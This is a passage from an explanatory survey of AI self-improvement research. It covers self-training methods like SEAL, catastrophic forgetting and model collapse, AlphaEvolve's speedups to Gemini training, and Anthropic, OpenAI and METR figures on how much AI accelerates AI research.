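Weco's test could reliably detect only an enormous difference. A reasonable size for a serious test would be 17 runs per improver, or 34 in all. These could run in parallel, so cost is a bigger obstacle than time.

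More runs might not help if the experimenters compare only the final grades. In the main run, the human-built agent had already taken AIDE₄₇ to 0.778, very close to where both sides of the ignition test finished. This may be near the best that any harness can do on these tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and this budget. If so, a good improver and a mediocre one would both reach that grade, but the good one would reach it sooner. A better test would set a target grade in advance and count the steps each improver needs to reach it, confirming the grade with fresh attempts. It could also include AIDE₀ as a third outer agent. The gap between AIDE₀ and AIDE₄₇ is probably wider than the gap between AIDE₄₇ and the human-built agent, so it might take fewer runs to detect.

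## Changing the weights: models that write training data for themselves and for others

The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AIDE² edited code but did not change the models' weights. A person can read a line of code and see what it does, such as retry a failed command, whereas a weight is a number like 0.0173 whose effect depends on billions of others. Researchers can find and alter the weights behind some individual facts, but nobody can tell from the numbers which to change to make a model better at law.

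A training program changes a network's weights by showing the network an example, calculating how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A model can still influence the result by writing the examples and choosing the settings.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a system from MIT that trains a model to write its own training data. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and short factual passages with questions about each. One round goes like this:

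1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit. It writes five such lists.
2. For each list, the system trains a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system keeps the list that led to the best answers.
5. After 50 passages, it trains the original model on the 50 winning lists, as examples of what to write.

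Step 5 teaches the model how to write useful lessons, so it aims at a meta-level improvement. It also takes a lot of computation. Each list gets three trials, so a round takes 750 small training runs, or about six hours on two high-end graphics chips.

After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 200 new passages, training on them either one at a time or all together:

| Training material | One passage | All 200 |
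|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own lists, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own lists, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passages alone hardly helped, and SEAL's lists were slightly more useful than those from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But changing the instruction helped even more than the two rounds of training. The untrained model reached 49.4% when the researchers asked it to rewrite each passage in several ways, and SEAL then raised that to 55.6%.

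In the second experiment, the model chose training settings instead of writing lessons. The tasks were ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. A version of Llama with one billion weights decided which ready-made variations of the examples to train on, such as rotations and flips, and how fast and how long to train. After practice on 11 puzzles, 29 of its 40 attempts (72.5%) led to a correct answer on 8 new puzzles, up from 8 of 40 (20%) before practice. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best human-designed settings, which scored 100%, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on ARC as a whole.

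### Forgetting

A model that improves itself has to keep its updates, and each update can damage what the model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model eight times in a row on new passages, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

A longer series did far more damage. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied SEAL's procedure to 100 passages in sequence. The model then answered 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages correctly, compared with 28.2% for the same model without any of this training.

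In their own method, the model chooses up to ten of its 28 layers to train, and it loses reward if its answers about earlier passages get worse. This raised the final score to 20.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from leaving much of the network unchanged, since always training the last ten layers gave 20.1%. Even with the new method, the model scored lower after 100 lessons than the 28.2% it scored without any.

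Other researchers have tried to limit how much a model forgets with each update. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) tests each self-edit against a limit on forgetting before accepting it. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) has the model generate sample inputs and record its answers before it learns anything new. Training then scales down the weight changes that conflict with those answers. Within one family of models, this method prevented a larger share of the forgetting in larger models.

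Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), from the laboratory that built SEAL, report the most encouraging result in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. A single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. The model acts as both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees an expert's demonstration, and the student learns from the teacher's guidance on the student's own attempts. Training on those attempts seems to matter. In a related experiment, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that copying the teacher's answers taught the model less and made it forget more. But the method needs expert demonstrations, which a self-improving system won't always have.

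### Training on a model's own output

A model can deteriorate by training on its own output, even when no new lessons overwrite old ones. If each version learns from text that the last one wrote, errors can compound until the output no longer resembles the original data, a problem researchers call model collapse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows mathematically that a round of such training can't improve a model's estimate of the real data unless it brings in new information. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a loop with no new information, in which a model that judged other models' answers trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It grew stricter each time until it rejected nearly everything.

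Filtering out bad examples may not stop a model from getting worse as it trains on its own output. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes four coding models that trained repeatedly on their own programs. The researchers tried four filters, including a check that the program compiled and the model's own scoring. None prevented collapse in every model family, and by the fifth round all four models scored close to zero on the hardest benchmark. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) finds that self-training changes a model's confidence far more than its knowledge. Keeping the examples the model was most confident about made its overconfidence worse, though only one run tested this.

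SEAL gets fresh information from the passages and from the answer key that scores each lesson. *Ambient Dataloops* (2026) cites earlier work in which an independent quality check prevented collapse.

A Google system is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it improves with almost no outside information. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a model only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes problems with answers, and the system keeps a problem if the model reaches the same answer in a fresh attempt and again after rewording the question. It drops problems that the model already solves every time. The model then learns from a teacher version of itself that can see the answers. This raised the score of Gemma 4 E2B, a small model, by 10.2 points on MMLU, a broad exam. Sick and colleagues think the training strengthened abilities that the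 model already had. If so, the result would fit the theory, but the gains should run out unless the model gets new information.

### Changing the harness and the weights together

Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, combine weight training with the kind of harness editing that the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full record of another agent's work. It then either rewrites that agent's harness or chooses a method for training its model, gpt-oss-120b, on the model's own scored attempts. In all three tasks, it edited the harness until progress stalled and then turned to the weights:

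| Task | Start | Harness only | Harness and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Running time of a program for graphics chips (microseconds) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues argue that weight training builds knowledge that no harness can supply. The chip result supports this best, since harness edits had barely reduced the running time. In the gene task, though, the gain came from two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative values, and a harness could easily include those lines. In the legal task, the system scored its training attempts on the same test cases that produced the final result, so 70.1% may overstate how well it would do on new cases.

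### ParetoRSI-Gym: choosing data for other models

SEAL and SIA train for one kind of task at a time, but a useful successor has to be good at many. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can choose training data that improves another model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code at once.

An agent has five rounds to train a model. In each round, it searches Hugging Face, a public library of datasets, and selects up to 40,000 examples. Many of these datasets were written by other language models, whose traits can pass to the trained model along with their skills. The agent also chooses some of the training settings and which earlier version of the model to continue from. After training, it sees the new version's practice scores and mistakes, and updates a file of notes for the next round. The final scores come from separate questions that the agent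 never sees.

The researchers tried three agents on three models with 3 to 7 billion weights. They judged each run by the version with the best practice score. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 5, raised the models' scores by an average of 2.3 points. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, raised them by 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw, running on a DeepSeek model, lowered them by 0.3.

Later rounds often undid earlier gains. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, the last version was not the best, and Claude Code's average gain had shrunk to about 1 point by the end. Its final versions differed from the starting models by these amounts, in percentage points:

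| Model | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −6.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −1.8 | +5.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | −4.9 | +0.4 | +13.1 | +2.2 | +12.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | −2.4 | −4.1 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.2 |

The large gain in medicine came partly from correcting the format of answers, because Ministral had often failed to end them with the letter of an option. The losses in mathematics have a clearer cause, which is training on short solutions. Each round limits the total length of the training text, so an agent can fit in more examples if the solutions are short. In one run, Claude Code chose short solutions for Olmo, which had been getting problems right by working through them at length, and Olmo's mathematics score fell by 20.1 points. The next round used long solutions and a seventh as many examples, and the score rose above its starting level.

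One run with Ministral shows how hard it is to improve a model in some subjects without making it worse in others. The second version improved in mathematics and code but scored 7.8 points below the starting model in medicine. Claude Code went back to the first version and chose new medical data, and the resulting model matched or beat the starting model in all five subjects. By the next round, the mathematics score had fallen below its starting level again.

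In 49 of 50 logged rounds, the agents chose thousands of examples without opening a single one in full. When a person chose from the data an agent had found, Ministral reached 65.7% in mathematics, compared with 34.6% for Claude Code's best version. But its science score fell from 27.7% to 19.7%, so human judgement did not remove the trade-off either.

### Does the model get better at writing data?

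In SEAL, a language model writes lessons and then trains on them. After two rounds of learning to write better lessons, the model's lessons led to higher scores than the original model's, by 2.5 to 11.4 points across the five writing instructions that Zweiger and colleagues tried. Because the same network writes the lessons and learns from them, it may have become easier to teach as well as better at writing lessons. Giving the trained model's lessons to the original model would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such test. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

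More rounds can make the model worse at writing data. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, ran SEAL for four rounds with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. When they instructed the model to rewrite each passage, which had worked best before, accuracy fell every round, from 50.3% to 40.7%. The rewrites were getting shorter, and the researchers suspect that the model was learning to write cautiously and leave facts out. When they instructed it to list implications instead, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 27.4%.

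Cheong and colleagues also let the model invent its own instructions, with a record of good and bad ones to consult. Accuracy peaked at 45.1% in the second round and then fell to 36.5%, as the model proposed nearly the same instruction each time. They departed from SEAL by leaving the original passages out of the training data, which may have made the model more likely to drift.

*FormulaSPIN* (2026) measures the accuracy of the training data a model writes for itself. The model writes spreadsheet formulas and was trained partly on its own output. The share of its formulas that exactly matched the correct ones rose from 71.4% to 76.1%, but the gains faded after three or four rounds. Writing training data and doing the task are the same skill for this model, much as editing its own code and doing its task are for a coding agent.

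*DataFoundry* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of writer and learner, which SEAL confounds, by training the same small model on the data from each round. GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed the same throughout, revised the instructions and code that turn textbooks and other documents into training examples. The small model's average mathematics score rose from 25.6 with the original process to 28.4 and 28.8 after the first two revisions, then fell to 26.1 after the third.

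ParetoRSI-Gym didn't measure whether its agents got better at choosing data. Their weights never changed, and only their notes and session history carried over between rounds. In one run, Claude Code noted that long worked answers to economics questions had helped in finance and looked for more of them, and the practice score rose from 18.8% to 26.0% in three rounds. Without a comparison run that had no notes or history, we can't tell whether the agent chose better data or the model just got more training. SIA has the same gap, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 made every decision and Hebbar and colleagues left training the decision-maker to future work.

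The models trained in ParetoRSI-Gym never took over choosing the data, so none of them helped train a successor. A direct test would let an improved model choose the data for the next one, though models this small may not be capable enough.

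## AlphaEvolve: a model that speeds up the training of its successor

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs to raise a score that a computer can calculate. It found a faster way to run part of the training for Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses. Unlike the small models in ParetoRSI-Gym, Gemini therefore helped to train its own successors, although it only sped up their training and didn't make them more capable.

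### How the search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the method. A user supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any version of the program and returns one or more numbers. The search then repeats these steps:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
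2. It puts these programs into a prompt, with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit, usually as a list of passages to find and the text to replace them with.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator. Each new program faces easy tests first, and only those that do well go on to harder and more expensive ones.
5. Promising programs join the database, where later rounds can build on them.

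The 2025 version used the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, the database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers. When Novikov and colleagues removed the database and gave the models the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse.

An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions from a model and gained nothing from using a larger one. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and it did better with the mix of Gemini models than with a single small model. This suggests that a better Gemini would also be better at finding improvements. But the paper compared models of different sizes on one mathematical problem, not successive generations of Gemini.

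### What it changed at Google

Training a model consists largely of multiplying huge grids of numbers. The program that does this on a chip, called a kernel, has to cut each grid into tiles, and the best tile size depends partly on the grid's shape and the chip's memory. Google's engineers had written rules for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules, timing each candidate on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The search used half of a collection of grid shapes taken from real use, and the researchers tested the result on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

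The 1% saving is much smaller than the 23% speedup because the kernel accounts for little of the training time. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel now takes 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its old time, a saving of 19%. For that to shorten the whole training run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it. Reducing the kernel's time to zero would therefore have shortened Gemini's training by only about 5%.

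The search also saved engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues say it did in days what had taken several months, while Google DeepMind says in its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that the work had taken weeks.

In Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve worked on a different kind of waste. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if it has processors free. The researchers used a simulator, based on records of past workloads, to score formulas for choosing which machine gets each job. AlphaEvolve arrived at this one:

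score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Higher scores are better. A machine where the job would take half of each scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A machine where it would take half the processor capacity but a tenth of the memory scores −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The second machine scores lower because the job would use up processor capacity and leave memory idle.

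The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and by May 2025 it had been running for over a year. This benefit continues but doesn't grow. It is unclear how much of the recovered capacity helps to train AI, because the formula balances ordinary processors and memory across all of Google's work.

The chip-design result was even smaller. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, and Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But Novikov and colleagues report that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been about the same without AlphaEvolve.

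AlphaEvolve also sped up another kernel, FlashAttention, by 32% for a model already in use. This makes the model cheaper to run, which could help a research agent built on it, but doesn't shorten training.

### What 1% per generation adds up to

Suppose training a model takes 100 days, and each generation cuts the next one's training time by 1%. The next model takes 99 days and the one after that takes 98.01. After five generations, the time is 100 × 0.99⁵ = 95.1 days. Halving the training time would take 69 generations.

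A developer could instead keep training for 100 days, in which case the five savings together would be equivalent to having 5.2% more compute (1/0.951 = 1.052). If every tenfold increase in compute added 10 points to a model's score on some test, 5.2% more would add 10 × log₁₀(1.052), or about 0.2 points.

Even this small total depends on each generation finding its 1% somewhere new. The tiling kernel originally took about 5% of training time, so it couldn't supply all five savings without being cut to almost nothing.

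A 1% saving also does almost nothing to make the next model better at finding further savings. The next Gemini may well be better at this, but mainly because Google has changed its design, data or size. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say that the feedback takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

### What would make the loop matter

The effect depends heavily on the size of each saving, and on whether the savings grow:

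| Saving in each generation | Training time after five generations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1 days |
| 11% | 55.8 days |
| 50% | 3.1 days |
| 1%, then 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% | 72.0 days |

AI agents have cut training time by 11% in one case and 50% in another, though in easier conditions. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes after each edit, and keeps the edit if the model's error falls. About 700 experiments cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that AlphaEvolve doubled the speed of one of the largest training systems at the payments company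 Klarna in three weeks, after trying nearly 6,000 programs.

Gemini's training code probably had less left to improve, since Google spends enough on training to justify years of expert tuning. ELITE also improved more slowly when it started from a better harness. A developer is unlikely to double its training speed five times in a row by the same method.

Shorter generations would also help. If a new model arrived every week and each one cut training time by another 1%, the total reduction after a year would be 41%. But a developer can look for more savings without waiting for a new model. AlphaEvolve's searches take days, so one version of Gemini could find dozens of savings before its successor is ready, if that many exist.

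For the loop to speed up, each successor has to find a larger saving than its predecessor did, as in the last row of the table, where the saving doubles every time. Cheaper training leads to this pattern only if the savings are used to train a noticeably better model. Otherwise, the improver has to raise the next model's ability directly.

Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve finds. The new model might then write on its own the kind of program that the old one reached only after thousands of attempts, and AlphaEvolve could start its next search from there. They present this as a natural next step and don't report having done it.

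### What Google reported in 2026

A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days, the system had found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It had also cut the data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage by 20%, and suggested ways to reduce the space software takes up by nearly 9%.

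These results show that Google is using AlphaEvolve in more of its systems, but most have little to do with how fast Gemini improves. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and in December 2025 Google Cloud was still citing the original 1%. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, praised a "counterintuitive" circuit that AlphaEvolve had contributed to the next TPUs. If this is the circuit from 2025, ordinary design software had found the same improvement.

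Google's leaders made larger claims about AI's part in building Gemini as a whole. In October, co-founder Sergey Brin said that researchers and models were now building the next version together, according to *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news report from ifeng. It also quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which states that AI agents write most of the company's production code, though people still review every change before it goes in.

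In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major reason for Gemini's recent progress and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists tasks that AI now helps with, including designing models, choosing training settings, generating data and finding bugs. These tasks cover much more of the development process than kernel optimization does, and some could make a model more capable.

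However, the release dates are weak evidence for the claim. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. They look more like variants of one generation than successive generations, each built by the last. More staff or more compute could also have sped up the releases.

### Which parts of building a model have a score

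AlphaEvolve tries thousands of programs in a search, far too many for people to judge one by one, so an automated evaluator tests them. A language model may propose a kernel that is slower or gives wrong answers, and without a reliable test to catch the error, later rounds would build on it.

The score must also be practical to compute. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate each candidate. That is enough to time a kernel but far too little to train a Gemini model, so the system can't test a new training method at full scale. It would have to test the method on a small model, and the result might not carry over to a larger one. In Karpathy's project, some 700 experiments yielded only about 20 changes that carried over.

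The parts of building a model differ widely in how well a machine can score them:

| Part of the work | What a machine can measure | What the score may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Running time, and whether the answers match | Errors on unusual inputs |
| Chip circuits | Size, power use, and whether the function is unchanged | Whether the chip will suit future models |
| Training method | A small model's error on new text | Whether the gain holds for a large model |
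| Training data | Test scores of a model trained on it | Skills outside the tests |
| Honesty and good judgement | Ratings by another model | Faults that the rater shares or overlooks |
| Choice of research direction | Little until the research is done | Most of what matters |

AlphaEvolve's reported savings for Gemini come from the top of this table, where scores are easy to compute and hard to fake. The loop needs larger gains in ability, which depend more on the rows below. AlphaEvolve can use a language model's ratings as a score, but Novikov and colleagues hadn't optimised it for that.

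Schmid argues that a loop isn't recursive until the system can also make its own tests harder without learning to cheat on them. This seems too strict for kernels, since saving another second is just as useful however many have already been saved. The objection applies better to tests of ability, because a model that answers every question correctly can't show further improvement. Measuring further progress then requires a harder test, which at present a person usually writes.

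Writing a good evaluator can be slow even in mathematics, where answers are relatively easy to check. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. When AlphaEvolve searched for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers, the evaluator rounded each method's numbers to the nearest whole or half before checking it, so that approximately correct methods couldn't pass.

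## Anthropic and OpenAI: how much current models speed up the next ones

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by working on tasks whose results a computer can score. Anthropic and OpenAI now give their models a much larger share of the work of building new models, including tasks that have no such score. Staff use each new model, sometimes before its release, to help build the next one, so each model takes over work from its predecessor. The whole company, staff and models together, does the improving.

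Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much their current models help build the next ones. Many of these figures measure activity, such as code written or hours agents run, which can rise a great deal without the next model arriving much sooner.

### Eight times as much code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs. The 80% figure is conservative because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining code.

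The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to do that, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of work.

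Writing code is also only part of research. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the independent AI evaluator METR, used several economic models to estimate what the eightfold rise implies for labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Every model gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

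Writing eight times as much code might only roughly double or triple output. Suppose code and all other work matter equally, so that output is the square root of their product. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If Claude also uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles.

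In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) considered an earlier staff survey, used in Anthropic's February risk report, weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, informal estimates from Anthropic's staff had reached about twelvefold by November.

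Many at Anthropic thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. Claude now also checks every proposed code change for faults. Anthropic ran this check on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

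Every model starts from the same code with the same goal, so this comparison is much stronger evidence that one model is better than another at improving code than a rising count of merged lines would be. ELITE and ParetoRSI-Gym included no such comparison. But the essay doesn't report how much time or compute each model used, so some of the difference could come from longer searches.

The size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, as Anthropic points out. Engineers have presumably spent years tuning the code that trains Claude, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster. Even a large speedup in one component may reduce total training time only slightly, as with AlphaEvolve's kernel at Google.

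In a second experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents more freedom and asked them to investigate whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

Their score was the share of a performance gap that they closed. The gap ran from how well the weak supervisor did on its own to how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, closing 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and closing 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

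Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working ordinary hours would put in about 80 hours in a week, so the agents worked roughly ten times as many hours. This makes the comparison uneven, but that may not matter to a company that can buy research time at that price.

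A bigger weakness is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A discovery can improve the next Claude only if it works at that size. Karpathy's autoresearch agent had a similar limitation on a smaller scale. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Claude has also improved at everyday work, which is less clearly defined. On the most open-ended tasks that staff give it, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. However, another copy of Claude decides which sessions count as successes, and it sees only whether the user had to correct the agent, not whether the work was worth doing. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure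 debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

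Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. An agent that makes no progress for eight hours still counts as a full day, so the agents didn't necessarily do three times as much research as the staff. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute.

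A smaller but perhaps more telling finding is that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers whose experiments had broken. One team stopped holding them to spend the time improving its systems. Agents had apparently taken over much of the troubleshooting, which freed time for both the experts and the researchers who would have waited to see them. Most of that benefit would not show up in counts of merged code.

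A more direct measure is how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

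What these rates are worth depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Take an invented case in which a task needs three hours of a person's time. The person gives it to an agent, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed:

| Agent's success rate | Person's average time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two-to-four-hour tasks, March) | 2 hours 49 minutes | 1.1 times |
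| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks, October) | 2 hours 7 minutes | 1.4 times |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1 hour 8 minutes | 2.7 times |
| 25% (serving code) | 2 hours 45 minutes | 1.1 times |

The success rate doubled between March and October, but the time saved in this example rises almost fivefold, from 11 minutes to 53. At a 23% success rate, checking the agent's work takes up most of the time it would otherwise save. The table also shows that one kind of work can hold back a project. A researcher with one monitoring task and one serving task would need 3 hours 53 minutes instead of six hours, a speedup of only about 1.5, and would spend most of that time on the serving code.

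When an agent fails, researchers correct it and let it carry on rather than simply starting again. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one such intervention. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, which makes the trend hard to interpret. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if they hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid work that agents get wrong.

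The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

### METR's estimate of the overall speedup

None of these figures measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR tried to measure this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at the company from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models for the work, according to a summary on an AI news site, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving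 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of one that the research group Epoch AI created. An index of this kind puts many benchmarks on one scale by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. Getting half the answers right on a hard test then counts for more than getting half right on an easy one, and models that took different tests can still be compared. METR measured how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025:

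| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If Anthropic's best models used to gain 10 points a year, the main analysis implies that they now gain 19. The low end of the other analyses implies 11.

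The range is this wide partly because the result depends on which models are counted. In its own work on whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI prepares the data in four ways. One keeps only models that beat every earlier release, and another keeps only the main numbered releases from three companies. With a handful of models on each side of October 2025, adding or dropping a few can change the slope considerably.

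Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the same pace of progress as before. The unreleased internal models make that reading much harder to defend, and including the latest one raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to dismiss. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, they account for part of the apparent acceleration.

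The index's points also have no natural unit, so a doubling in points gained per year need not mean that useful progress has doubled. Models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which mostly contain tasks with clear answers. METR is uncertain how the index relates to wider real-world ability.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A company can improve its models faster by buying more chips or hiring more people, and neither would be evidence of a loop. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

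In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Attributing 0.8 of a doubling to AI gives nearly the same number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74) and leaves a factor of about 1.15 for everything else. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. Cotra argues that for overall progress to double, researchers themselves must be working many times faster.

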